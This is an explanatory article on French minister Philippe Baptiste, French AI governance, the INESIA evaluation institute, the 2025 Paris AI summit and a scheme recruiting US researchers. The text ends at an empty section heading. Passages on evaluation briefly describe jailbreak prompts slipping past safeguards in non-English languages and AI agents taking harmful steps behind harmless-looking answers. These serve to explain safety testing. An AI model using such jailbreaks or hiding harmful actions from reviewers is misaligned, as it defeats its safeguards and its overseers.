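# Philippe Baptiste on French AI research policy and the 2025 AI Action Summit

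## Baptiste's career and the AI policy he inherited, to December 2024

Philippe Baptiste, born on 28 March 1972, is a French computer scientist who became France's minister for higher education and research on 23 December 2024 and still held the post in March 2026. Before joining the government he ran CNES, the national space agency. He has never been France's AI minister, a title usually held by a junior minister at the economy ministry, but his department also has a role in AI policy. It oversees the universities that train AI specialists and many of the public laboratories that employ them, and it jointly supervises Inria, the national research institute for digital science, with the economy ministry. Its decisions on posts, doctoral grants and supercomputers strongly affect how much AI research France can do outside private companies.

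### Scheduling research

Baptiste trained as an engineer at the École des Mines in Nancy and took further degrees at Strathclyde and the Sorbonne, according to BMBWF's *Philippe Baptiste* (2025), a CV issued by the Austrian ministry for education and science. He completed his doctorate at the University of Technology of Compiègne in 1998 while working in the research department of Bouygues, a construction and telecommunications group. His subject was scheduling, a problem that arises in factories, airlines and building sites. Baptiste's *Constraint Based Scheduling* (2006), a set of lecture slides, defines it as deciding when to carry out each activity in a set, at the lowest overall cost, with limited time and resources.

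The slides contain an example small enough to work through by hand. One machine has to do three jobs, one at a time, and cannot interrupt a job once it has started.

| Job | Earliest start | Deadline | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 17 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 11 | 3 |

Job A must go last, even though it looks free to start at once. Checking the jobs two at a time turns up no problem, since A fits before B alone and before C alone. But with all three jobs, if A did not go last, B or C would, and all 13 hours of work would have to be finished by hour 11. B and C cannot start before hour 1 and need 7 hours between them, so A cannot start before hour 8. A program that makes this deduction can rule out every schedule with an earlier start for A without trying any of them.

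Specialists call this kind of deduction constraint propagation, and the rule used here edge-finding. A naive program would compare each job with every possible group of the others, and the number of comparisons would roughly double with each job added, reaching about 20 million for 20 jobs. Much of the research in the field is on ways to avoid this. For edge-finding, only groups defined by a start time and a deadline need checking, and the best algorithm Baptiste cited takes time proportional to n log n for n jobs, which grows only slightly faster than the number of jobs. Propagation rarely settles the whole schedule, so the program then guesses which job goes first, propagates again, and backs up when it hits a contradiction.

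Baptiste and two co-authors set out these methods in the book *Constraint-Based Scheduling* (Baptiste, Le Pape and Nuijten, 2001). By then he had won two prizes for the work. On 27 April 2000 he received first prize, worth 10,000 francs, in the Robert Faure competition of the French operations research society, which favours work that joins theory to application. The result appeared in the society's bulletin, in the issue that opens with Culioli and Partouche-Zembra's *La Recherche Opérationnelle dans une compagnie aérienne* (2000). On 9 November, in Dublin, he collected the Cor Baayen award, a European prize for the most promising young researcher in computer science and applied mathematics. ERCIM News' *Philippe Baptiste Winner of the 2000 Cor Baayen Award* (2001) credited him with settling the complexity of several scheduling problems that had been open for years, which meant working out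 whether to expect a fast exact method for solving them.

Constraint programming counted as AI by the standards of the time. Gomes (2000), in *Artificial intelligence and operations research*, listed it among AI's ways of representing knowledge, and Krzysztof Apt, writing in ERCIM News, described the field as a mixture of AI, operations research and mathematical logic. But it works very differently from the machine learning behind today's chatbots and image generators. In constraint programming, as Baptiste and colleagues presented it, a person first states the conditions a valid solution must satisfy, and separate algorithms then search for one. In machine learning, instead of writing rules, engineers adjust millions or billions of numerical parameters until a system's output fits a large body of examples, and it is hard to tell afterwards what the system has learned. An exact constraint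 solver can also prove that no valid schedule exists, while a language model's answer comes with no such guarantee unless something else checks it.

*Philippe Baptiste*, the official biography from the space agency CNES, lists AI among his specialities, along with algorithms, combinatorial optimisation and operational research, and credits him with some 150 publications and communications. The description is fair if AI is taken in its older, broader sense, since his scientific reputation rests on scheduling rather than neural networks. He came to office knowing computer science much better than most ministers do.

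### Laboratories, ministries, industry and space

Baptiste joined the CNRS, the largest French public research organisation, in 1999 and spent 2000 to 2001 at IBM's Watson Research Center. From 2002 to 2012 he taught at the École Polytechnique, where he also headed the computer science laboratory. He then created the CNRS institute that covers computer science. In May 2013 he became head of strategy and innovation in the government's directorate general for research and innovation, and in 2014 he became deputy chief executive of the CNRS. He also sat on the board of Inria at one time.

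He then worked at the oil company Total in 2016 and 2017, first as chief scientific officer and later as chief technology officer. In May 2017 he became chief of staff to Frédérique Vidal, research minister at the start of Emmanuel Macron's presidency. AEF info's *Philippe Baptiste quitte ses fonctions de directeur de cabinet de Frédérique Vidal* (2019) reported that he would leave on 15 April 2019 for the private sector, but did not name the employer. The biography from CNES and a later one, Les Rencontres Économiques' *Philippe Baptiste*, both next list him as an adviser to the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, in November 2019.

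The dates from 2020 are firmer because they come from the declaration of interests that Baptiste, as a minister, had to file with the HATVP, the French authority for transparency in public life. The declaration, signed on 2 November 2025, lists a research post at the CNRS until October 2020, a partnership at the Boston Consulting Group from November 2020 to April 2021, and the presidency of CNES from April 2021 to December 2024. While at CNES, he led the French delegation to the European Space Agency. According to CNES, he helped found several start-ups earlier in his career. He declared no direct shareholdings.

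When Baptiste became minister, he had already worked in the department twice, once as an official and once as the minister's closest aide. He had also helped run the CNRS, which he would now supervise. He had never held elected office.

### Who decides on AI in France

The president, the prime minister, and the economy and research ministries share responsibility for French AI policy. The president sets its direction and makes the large announcements. Macron launched the national AI strategy and invited governments and companies to the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The prime minister arbitrates between ministries and oversees the secretariat that manages France 2030, the 54-billion-euro state investment plan that pays for much of the strategy. The economy ministry is responsible for industry and digital companies. The junior minister for AI has been attached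 to it since December 2024, except for a few days in October 2025. The research ministry is responsible for the universities and public research bodies, and Inria coordinates the research part of the strategy.

The encyclopedia article *Minister of Higher Education, Research and Innovation (France)* describes the development of AI as a responsibility shared by the research and economy ministers. Many measures carry several signatures. Press releases from the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche in Baptiste's first year, for example, present programmes in the joint names of Baptiste, the AI minister Clara Chappaz and Bruno Bonnell, the official in charge of France 2030. Such a release is weak evidence that any one of the three had the idea or found the money.

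When Chappaz became secretary of state for AI and digital affairs in September 2024, she was attached to the research ministry, then under Patrick Hetzel. Three months later parliament brought the government down. The Président de la République's *Décret du 23 décembre 2024 relatif à la composition du Gouvernement* (2024), which named François Bayrou's ministers, kept Chappaz in the same field but moved her to the economy ministry, so the research ministry lost the AI portfolio. The research ministry also lost its independence, because the decree placed Baptiste under Élisabeth Borne, the minister for education, higher education and research. He could attend cabinet only for matters within his own remit.

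Hetzel objected publicly in his farewell speech, *Discours de passation des pouvoirs de Monsieur Patrick Hetzel* (Hetzel, 2024). He said he had fought to have Chappaz's office attached to research and was sad to see her go to "Bercy" (the economy ministry). He argued that France would make its next leap in AI by going back up the chain from products to research, and that the minister for AI therefore belonged with the researchers. There was also a clear case for Bercy, since most of the companies that build and buy AI look to the economy ministry. Hetzel had an obvious interest in the size of his old department, but he was right that the move separated responsibility for AI from responsibility for the people who study it.

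### The strategy and the November 2024 roadmap

The national AI strategy that Baptiste inherited was in its second phase. Macron had launched the first in March 2018, after a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani. It concentrated on research, with four interdisciplinary institutes, new chairs and doctoral grants, and a public supercomputer called Jean Zay. The second phase, announced in November 2021 and financed through France 2030, put more emphasis on training and on getting AI into companies. Its best-known result in higher education is the nine AI clusters, university-based centres for research and training that the government selected in 2024. A third phase began in 2025, after Baptiste's arrival.

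Hetzel had added a plan of his own, a roadmap presented on 19 November 2024 (Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, 2024). It covers subjects from student canteens to university autonomy and includes one page of ten AI measures, under the heading of making France a great power in an AI "at the service of the French". Three concern the supply side: more computing infrastructure and data centres for researchers and companies; easier access to public machines for companies, especially small ones; and faster transfer of knowledge from public laboratories to business. Three more come under the label of a "third European way": science days at the coming Paris summit, training for top-level experts, and regulation that is "balanced and favourable to innovation".

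The other four are about the use of AI. The ministry wanted to encourage it at work and in public services, introduce it as a teaching tool in higher education, and equip its own staff with it. It also planned "AI cafés", public sessions meant to train several hundred thousand people.

The AI page gives no funding figures for any of this. It doesn't mention testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities or research into making them safe, and it mentions regulation only as something that should not hinder innovation. The government did launch INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025, but it gave the job of steering it to the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry. The research ministry's AI priorities at the end of 2024 were computing power, skills and adoption. The government Hetzel served in fell about two weeks after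 the roadmap came out, so he had almost no time to carry it out.

### The handover speech

Baptiste took over on 24 December 2024, in a ceremony with Hetzel and Chappaz at the ministry's old seat in rue Descartes. His handover speech, *Discours de passation des pouvoirs de Monsieur Philippe Baptiste* (Baptiste, 2024), began with the cyclone that had struck the French island territory of Mayotte ten days earlier, then described a divided National Assembly, a fallen government and a country running on a provisional budget.

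Baptiste mentioned AI twice. He first called digital technology and AI one of the major levers for preparing the country's future, and thanked Chappaz for what she had done and would go on doing to guarantee French sovereignty in the field. Sovereignty, a recurring term in French technology policy, means being able to act without depending on foreign suppliers. His thanks also implied that the task was hers. He later included AI in a list of recent French scientific successes, alongside a powerful brain scanner and the Ariane 6 rocket. He said Inria's work combining AI with weather forecasting made France a leader in climate modelling, with results "much richer" than those of the American technology giants' AI models. He did not name the Inria model or say by what measure it was richer.

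He said much more about science in general. "I am a researcher, first and foremost," he told the audience, recalling years in laboratories in Compiègne, the United States and Australia, and at the École Polytechnique. He said research needs researchers to defend it in public life and put it at the centre of political choices. He said he believed in progress but rejected what he called blissful solutionism, the idea that technology will fix everything. He promised to guarantee the independence of research, and criticised French research as too often scattered and hard to coordinate.

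Baptiste acknowledged the funding problem but promised no money. He said that the state spends a great deal, including on social programs, and that its debt repayments nearly equal the budget of the schools ministry. France, he said, invests less in research, higher education and innovation than the leading research countries do. He credited France 2030 and the research programming law, which sets out planned public research spending for 2021 to 2030, with giving the sector new momentum. But he told universities, many of which were already short of funds, that each would have to make choices and set priorities. Hetzel had been more specific that day, calling research spending of 2.2% of GDP insufficient.

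The speech does not mention the risks of AI, its evaluation or regulation, or the AI Action Summit, which was less than seven weeks away. Baptiste did praise "risk research programmes", but these fund bold projects that may fail and are unrelated to the dangers of AI. The omissions may not mean much, because handover speeches are short and ceremonial, he had been a minister for one day, and the person responsible for AI was in the room. Still, Hetzel mentioned the summit in his own speech and made an argument about where AI belonged in government, which Baptiste did not take up. Hetzel warned that a ministry under the schools minister tends to lose out to schools. Baptiste instead cited a flattering precedent, the physicist Hubert Curien, who had worked under Lionel Jospin in the same arrangement in 1988.

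### Later governments

Baptiste kept his post when Sébastien Lecornu's short-lived first government replaced Bayrou's in October 2025. Macron then formed Lecornu's second government with the *Décret du 12 octobre 2025 relatif à la composition du Gouvernement* (Président de la République, 2025), which made Baptiste a full minister, no longer under the education minister, and added space to his title. The addition suited a former head of CNES, though an earlier decree, quoted in a written answer in the Assemblée nationale (2012), had already given the research minister authority over space policy. Baptiste spoke in the National Assembly under his new title on 25 March 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Deuxième séance du mercredi 25 mars 2026*, 2026).

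Baptiste's promotion did not bring back the AI portfolio. In Lecornu's first government, AI and digital affairs went to Naïma Moutchou, a full minister who was also responsible for the civil service. In the second, the portfolio returned to the economy ministry under a junior minister, Anne Le Hénanff.

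## The Paris summit and the founding of INESIA, from early 2025

On 31 January 2025, five weeks after Baptiste took office, the AI minister Clara Chappaz inaugurated INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. Its job is to test AI systems and help the state deal with the risks they pose. It has no legal personality of its own, and four existing public bodies share the work. Baptiste's only firm link to the institute is through one of them, Inria, which answers partly to his ministry.

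Baptiste also gave a new-year address to universities and research bodies that day. Three weeks later, a deputy questioning him in parliament recalled that he had opened it with his "absolute priority", rooting higher education in the regions, according to the hearing record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 28* (2025).

### How evaluators test an AI system

Evaluating an AI system is a kind of measurement. Evaluators pick a property, such as accuracy or refusal to help with crimes, and write tasks that should reveal it. They decide how to mark the answers, then run the system many times and count the results. Most of what they know about a language model comes from watching its behavior, because it is hard to tell from its parameters what it has learned.

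Singapore's AI safety institute led one such test in 2025, with France and seven other partners, to find out whether a model that behaves well in English also does so in other languages. They began with requests that a model should refuse or handle with care, on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and intellectual property. Some were "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get round a model's safeguards. The teams translated these requests, producing more than 6,000 new prompts, and put them to two models that anyone can download. The exercise covered ten languages, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Both people and another language model marked the replies.

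The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, so a developer who tests only in English may overestimate how safe a product is for French users. The automatic marker's reliability also varied by language. This matters because human marking is slow and expensive, and evaluators increasingly rely on machines instead.

A test like this can reveal faults but can't rule them out, because testers try only a tiny sample of what users might type. The result also depends on the access developers give. Some let evaluators test a model early, or a version without its safeguards, while others offer only the finished product. An institute with no legal powers has to negotiate for this access.

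### A grouping instead of an authority

The prime minister's defence and security secretariat (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate (DGE) steer INESIA. They already had authority over two of its four members.

| Member | What it contributes | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | Cybersecurity | SGDSN |
| Inria | Research in digital science | Research and economy ministries |
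| LNE | Measurement and testing | Economy ministry (industry) |
| PEReN | Technical expertise for digital regulators | DGE |

INESIA has three missions, according to LNE (2025), the national metrology laboratory: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. It receives funding from France 2030. LNE began evaluating AI systems long before chatbots, and had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of language systems, image systems and robots over more than 15 years. Measuring how often a system recognises an image correctly is easier than finding out what a general-purpose model might help a determined attacker do. ANSSI's knowledge of how attackers work is more useful for the second task.

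Ministers presented the institute mainly as a way to build public trust. Chappaz said at the announcement that it would help people "to use AI in confidence", as indiplomacy reported. A week later the prime minister, François Bayrou, called it a first in Europe in the Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the dossier for a government meeting on AI. That is wrong unless "Europe" means the European Union, because Britain had had an AI safety institute since November 2023. *The AI Race* (De Giovanni, 2025), an article for a law firm, linked the launch to commitments France had made at the Seoul AI summit of May 2024.

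The government had good reasons to avoid creating a new body. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) described the mission as bringing together the main specialists France already had. These specialists are scarce, and a new agency would have had to recruit them from the laboratories it needed as partners. Bayrou's government also had no majority in the National Assembly and was still struggling to pass a budget. The summit was ten days away, and a bill to set up an authority could have taken many months.

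A year earlier, *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA* (2024), from the think tank Institut Montaigne, had gone further by proposing an evaluation centre first, and then an authority with a basis in law. Its starting point was the first global AI summit, held in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries including France undertook to identify and evaluate the risks of AI and to base their governance on those risks. Britain and the United States had quickly begun to concentrate on threats to national security from "frontier AI", the few general-purpose models above a certain level of performance. Institut Montaigne saw evaluation as a key tool for building the global governance then taking shape, in which a country that could not test the models would presumably have less say.

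INESIA resembles the first half of that plan. Without legal personality, it cannot sign contracts or employ anyone in its own name, and it depends on four members that each have other work. One of its two supervisors, the DGE, must also help French AI companies grow, so it may not welcome an unflattering report on one of them. An independent authority could have had its own budget and a head who answered to parliament.

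A French authority might still have had little power over the largest models, because the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, rather than national regulators, demand access to them. So the case for such an authority rests more on independence and steady funding than on legal powers. The grouping was probably the only thing the government could have launched before the summit, which is a better reason for launching it than for keeping it afterwards.

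Baptiste seems to have had no direct part in any of this. LNE's account names Chappaz and the two steering bodies but not him. His ministry helps supervise Inria, but that does not show that he helped design the institute or has directed its work.

### The science conference

Baptiste took part in the week of events that led up to the AI Action Summit. On 6 and 7 February, the Institut Polytechnique de Paris held the conference "AI, Science, and Society" at the École Polytechnique, where he had once taught. The mathematician Eric Moulines and the American computer scientist Michael Jordan prepared it, according to École Polytechnique (2025). Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025) reports 94 speakers and more than 3,800 participants, and lists Baptiste as one of three ministers present, with Chappaz and the minister for the French-speaking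 world. It quotes many of the speakers but not him, and no text of a speech by him there has been found.

Several speakers wanted to widen the discussion beyond safety. Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, said that "we must go beyond mere AI safety" and ask how to design systems that strengthen democracy. Jordan wanted governments to regulate what results when people and algorithms interact, instead of the algorithms themselves. Most of the scientists favoured open-source AI, to keep a few companies from gaining too much power.

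The Institut Polytechnique de Paris also reported a consensus that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks, did not exist and might never exist in its classical definition. The field as a whole had no such consensus. A week earlier, 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had published the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned to inform the Paris summit. The experts disagreed about how fast AI would advance and treated very rapid progress as a real possibility.

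### The summit and the argument about safety

Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, chaired the summit at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February. Anne Bouverot, a former telecommunications executive, organised it. In 2024 she and the economist Philippe Aghion had led a commission that made 25 recommendations for boosting the French AI sector, and Macron then asked her to run the summit, as she told the Académie des technologies (2026). Investment was prominent from the start. Macron had just announced 109 billion euros of mostly private money for AI in France, and he greeted entrepreneurs and investors along with the ministers and heads of state in his speech closing the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025).

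The main new institution was Current AI, a foundation for AI projects in the public interest. It began with about 400 million dollars, with a goal of reaching 2.5 billion over five years. When Bouverot appeared before deputies at the Assemblée nationale, one of them spoke as if the foundation already had the 2.5 billion. The government's website, info.gouv.fr, also listed smaller initiatives, including a comparison of the energy performance of more than 200 models and a ranking of the safety of AI systems for use in high-risk settings.

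About sixty signatories, including China, India and the European Union, approved a non-binding declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It called for wider access to the technology, for AI that is open, transparent, safe and trustworthy, and for less concentrated markets. It also covered jobs, the environment and international cooperation.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The British government said the declaration gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

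Many people who worked on AI safety were disappointed too. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity and said the next one should focus more on how quickly AI was advancing and on its security risks. Critics also objected to how the summit handled earlier commitments. In Seoul, sixteen companies had promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their most advanced models before the Paris meeting. Paris was the obvious place to check whether they had done so and whether the plans were any good, but the declaration only noted the voluntary commitments and praised the earlier summits' work on safety.

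The organisers chose five themes for the summit (public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance) and put safety under trust. The earlier summits had concentrated on safety, and France wanted a broader meeting that would also interest countries without frontier AI companies, whose governments had more immediate worries about access and jobs. Judging by the number of signatories, this seems to have worked, at least as diplomacy.

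The French could also point to technical work. ANSSI led a joint analysis of cyber risks, *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (2025), with contributions from the other three members of INESIA, as well as the data protection authority and the defence ministry's AI agency. According to ANSSI, nineteen international partners signed the English version. ANSSI also called for more research on evaluating AI and interpreting its results. The analysis was useful, and it was evidence that INESIA's four members could cooperate without a new agency. But cyber risk was only part of the critics' concern, and they were right on their main point, that the declaration contained no new commitment on advanced models.

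### Baptiste on the risks of AI

Eight days after the summit, Baptiste spent almost two hours before the National Assembly's committee on culture and education. Most questions were about university budgets, student poverty and unrest on campuses. He brought up AI himself in his opening remarks, saying that disinformation, amplified by social networks and sometimes by AI, was damaging the truth. He said research had to guarantee accuracy.

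Virginie Duby-Muller, a conservative deputy, cited a survey in which 61% of French people saw AI as more of a threat than an opportunity. She asked Baptiste how he would protect the reliability of scientific data. Speaking first as a researcher, he said the AI wave that society saw approaching had already reached the laboratories. Nearly all his colleagues used generative AI to help write their papers, he said, and it was transforming whole areas of experimental research, including biology, materials science and the search for new drugs. He said students should learn early how the algorithms work and what their limits are.

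Describing those limits, he said that AI only repeats and connects what already exists, though "with a grace superior to the parrot's", and that in doing so it introduces and reproduces biases that people need to spot. The parrot was probably an allusion to "stochastic parrots", a phrase for language models that string words together without understanding them. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors made the phrase famous in 2021.

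The warning about bias is sound, but the description understated what the technology could do even in early 2025. At a conference he had attended less than two weeks before, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind had recounted the history of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, including many that nobody had worked out in a laboratory. AlphaFold learned from known structures, so one could say it connects what already exists, but the same could be said of a good deal of human science. His own examples from biology and drug research also fit poorly with the idea of a machine that only repeats.

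How AI is described affects which risks seem serious. If AI is a graceful parrot, the main dangers are the ones Baptiste discussed: errors, prejudice and floods of bad text. A system that can find new results might also find a new way to attack a computer network. The British and American approach that Institut Montaigne had described includes testing for that kind of ability.

Another deputy, Violette Spillebout, asked about false information and "predatory" journals, which publish papers without proper peer review. Baptiste said the state should trust researchers to deal with automatically generated fake papers. The state could help with tools, as his ministry had done with open-source software and shared research data, but he did not think the decisions should be national. He said scientists would organise field by field and agree on international positions, for instance through their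 journals.

This is a reasonable answer for journals. Researchers already run them across borders, and a ministry that ruled on which papers were genuine would threaten the academic freedom he had promised to defend. The approach is less clearly suited to AI models, because scientists can't stop a company from releasing an unsafe product the way journal editors can reject a bad paper.

Baptiste did not mention INESIA or the summit at the hearing. One deputy, Céline Calvez, cited the summit as a reminder of the need to invest in skills, then asked about women in science. He answered only the question about women. His silence is weak evidence of indifference, because the committee dealt with education and nobody asked him about testing advanced models. It is consistent with the division of labour in the government, where other people were responsible for safety testing. A later hearing on the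 follow-up to the summit, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44*, was with Chappaz.

### INESIA's work to December 2026

INESIA gave France a team to send to the international network of AI safety institutes. France was already one of the network's ten founding members when it began in November 2024, although LNE dated French membership from INESIA's creation. The multilingual test was one of the network's joint exercises. In another, also in 2025, France and its partners tested AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions using software tools. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Agents are harder to evaluate than chatbots because an agent can take a harmful step and still give a harmless-looking final answer, so testers have to read the whole record of its actions.

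Several governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes during the same year. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December the network took a new name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science. INESIA's name did not need to change because it already put evaluation first, followed by *sécurité*, which can mean either safety or security in French.

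LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a post of 1 October from a CNRS information service, reported that Inria was launching a 13.5 million euro programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems. The programme came with a scientific roadmap and answered ANSSI's call at the summit for more evaluation research. The trouble with automatic marking in the multilingual test had shown the need for such research. For comparison, Britain gave the team that became its institute an initial 100 million pounds in 2023, though that paid for a whole organisation and the French sum is for one research programme.

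The Inria programme is also the part of INESIA's field closest to Baptiste's responsibilities. In February 2025 he had told deputies that France needed research agencies to set strategic priorities in fields such as AI and to avoid spreading money too thinly. A national evaluation programme led by Inria is consistent with that view, but isn't evidence that he asked for it.

INESIA published the first work of its own on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after its launch, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). The British institute had published its first test results in May 2024, about six months after it opened, but it had its own staff and much more money. Boursorama described France as far behind the United States and China in building AI models and trying to gain influence through safety instead.

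## Recruiting researchers from the United States and the research budget, from March 2025

In March 2025 Baptiste asked French universities and research bodies how they could take in scientists leaving the United States. Within two months the state had put 100 million euros into a scheme called Choose France for Science, which pays part of the cost of bringing researchers to France. By January 2026 it had selected 46 people, nearly all from American institutions. AI was one of its priority fields, but climate and health drew more attention. Many of the universities expected to pay the rest were already in deficit.

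### The appeal

Donald Trump's administration began cutting federal research funding soon after he returned to office in January 2025, and tried to dismiss hundreds of people working on health and climate. In early March a left-wing deputy, Édouard Bénard, asked in the National Assembly whether France would offer asylum to American scientists. The Assemblée nationale's *Accueil des scientifiques étrangers* records Baptiste's reply that he was receiving countless enquiries, in fields from the humanities to engineering and AI. He did not promise asylum or a new scheme, but said France should strengthen the junior and senior research chairs it already had for hiring scientists from abroad.

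He soon went further in a letter to French institutions, which the news agency AFP reported on 9 March. "Many well-known researchers are already questioning their future in the United States," he wrote, adding that France would naturally wish to welcome "a certain number of them" (The Edition, 2025). He wanted concrete proposals by the end of the month (News Tank, *Accueil de chercheurs US*, 2025). He also drafted a joint letter from European ministers to the EU's research commissioner, calling for "immediate action" (European Newsroom, 2025). Baptiste's personal role is much clearer here than in the founding of INESIA, since he initiated both letters.

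In March 2025, American border officers turned back a French space researcher on his way to a conference near Houston. Baptiste told AFP on 19 March that the reason was apparently messages on the man's phone criticising the Trump administration's research policy. The US Department of Homeland Security denied any political motive and said the researcher was carrying confidential information from Los Alamos National Laboratory, in breach of a non-disclosure agreement. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right.

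When senators asked on 9 April how many researchers France would take, and which ones, Baptiste said he did not know. Aix-Marseille University, which had started its own scheme, had received hundreds of applications, but nobody could tell how many applicants would move. News Tank's *Nous ne pouvons pas transiger avec les libertés académiques* (2025) reports that he expected many postdoctoral researchers to want to return. For scientists who were established but not yet full professors, he proposed packages of about 1 million euros over three years, similar to European Research Council grants. He would deal with international stars case by case.

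### How the scheme works

The national research funding agency, ANR, opened the Choose France for Science scheme to institutions in April 2025. Official accounts usually date it from 5 May, when Macron promoted it at the Choose Europe for Science meeting at the Sorbonne. France pledged 100 million euros there and the European Union 500 million, according to News Tank's *Choose Europe for science* (2025). The French money comes from France 2030, not the ordinary budget of Baptiste's ministry.

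The French host institution applies for the money, according to IRDiRC's *The French National Research Agency announces the launch*. The state pays up to half the cost of a project, up to a maximum of 2.5 million euros per person, according to the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *The Choose France for Science initiative* (2026). The host provides the rest from its own budget or with money from local authorities and companies. Funding lasts two to three years, after which the researcher must apply for a competitive European or international grant. The job can be permanent or fixed-term.

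*The Choose France for Science programme* (2026), from the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research, lists seven priority areas. One is "digital technology and artificial intelligence", and another covers digital components, systems and infrastructure. The other five are health, climate, space, agriculture and low-carbon energy. The jury, led by the immunologist Alain Fischer, can also select outstanding people from outside these areas. Applications have no closing date.

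The state's 100 million euros would fund 40 awards at the maximum of 2.5 million each. If a typical project cost the 1 million that Baptiste had described to the Senate, the state's half would be 500,000 euros, and the money would cover 200 people. The total therefore depends heavily on how many stars France hires.

### The first recruits

Candidates and institutions had opened more than 2,000 application files by 19 January 2026 but submitted only 119, of which the jury accepted 46, or 39%. Of these 46 researchers, 41 were coming from the United States, including eight from Columbia University, according to the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Profile of the first 46 recipients* (2026). The group included 19 Americans and 13 French nationals. The CNRS was to host 15 of the 46 and Aix-Marseille 12, according to Campus France's *Choose France for Science* (2026).

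By the latest count, the scheme had enabled around 60 researchers to move their work to France after leaving the United States. Donatienne Hissard, the head of Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, gave this figure to The PIE News in June 2026 (*France strengthens push to become leading destination for global researchers*, 2026).

Baptiste called the programme "a gamble — and a successful one" in February 2026, and said it would continue. The government's aim was to attract several dozen leading researchers, according to DGRI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), the annual report of the ministry's research directorate, and by that standard he was right. It is less clear how many would have come anyway. Damien Guironnet, a French polymer chemist, moved to a CNRS laboratory in Grenoble in February 2026 after twelve years at the University of Illinois. He said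 in CNRS Chimie's *Choose France for Science* that he was already preparing his return when the programme began, though American funding troubles had strengthened his resolve. The programme helped give him equipment comparable to what he had left behind.

There seems to be no separate figure for AI researchers. Campus France names AI among the recruits' fields, but the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research counts it together with the rest of digital technology. The ministry's *Profil des 33 premiers lauréats* (2025), which highlighted the scheme's strong appeal in health research, gives some idea of the scale. The largest field had 37% of these 33 people and no other had more than 21%, so digital technology and AI together accounted for seven at most. The January profile highlighted climate.

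This is not surprising, given what was happening in the United States. In *Mobilité des chercheurs et restrictions américaines*, a note for the think tank Ifri, Badaoui (2026) argues for recruiting AI researchers in particular. She reports that new AI-related grants from the National Science Foundation, a major American funder of basic research, fell by about 25% in 2025. But the administration also proposed raising the foundation's AI spending by 23% in 2026, while cutting large areas of basic research. AI specialists can also find well-paid work in private laboratories, which is much harder for climate scientists.

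Badaoui argues that Europe has plenty of skilled people in technology but struggles to keep them, raise private money and provide enough computing power. A start-up grant of two or three years can at best help keep them. She also cites a finding that 60% of the largest American AI start-ups had an immigrant co-founder, usually someone who had arrived as a student. Choose France for Science has mostly recruited established researchers, so it would miss such people.

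### Academic freedom at home and abroad

Baptiste presented the recruitment partly as a defence of academic freedom. He told senators on 9 April that France could not compromise on it. When he spoke about French campuses, though, he was mainly concerned about violence and intimidation rather than government pressure. He said that "extremisms of all kinds" threatened academic freedom and that in a few universities people dreamed only of tearing each other apart, mostly over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

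He wanted universities to debate that conflict, with opposing views and without violence. He said academic freedom had legal limits and did not protect racist or antisemitic acts or sexual violence. He supported a Senate bill on antisemitism that would let a university president move a disciplinary case to a panel outside the university. In his view, this respected academic freedom because the president would decide.

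Some researchers were more worried about the government. SUFS (2025), a statement from the French branch of the protest movement Stand Up for Science, complained of growing political interference in research and cited the performance contracts Baptiste had recently announced. These contracts cover all of a university's missions and its finances, and the state's regional education chiefs negotiate them. They give the state more influence over a university's priorities, but this is very different from the American practice Badaoui describes of searching research for forbidden words.

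Baptiste had already ruled out using the 2025 review of the research programming law to write academic freedom into the constitution. He told News Tank in *Atterrir à l'été 2025 pour la revoyure de la LPR* (2025) that France had strong guarantees, though they could one day come under threat, and that a society that understood the importance of research was the better protection. This was a weak answer to the danger he saw in the United States, because public support takes years to build and a hostile government with a majority could change an ordinary law much faster than the constitution.

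SUFS said on 23 April that PAUSE, a French programme for scientists in exile, had lost 60% of its budget that year. Two weeks later, in his *Discours de Philippe Baptiste au Forum Inspireurope* (2025), Baptiste praised PAUSE for helping more than 700 people from over 40 countries. He said his ministry had given it "constant support" and that the new scheme would complement it, but he did not mention a cut. If the SUFS figure is right, the state was reducing its help for scientists in danger while finding new money for researchers who mostly had good careers in America.

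### Courting foreigners with universities in deficit

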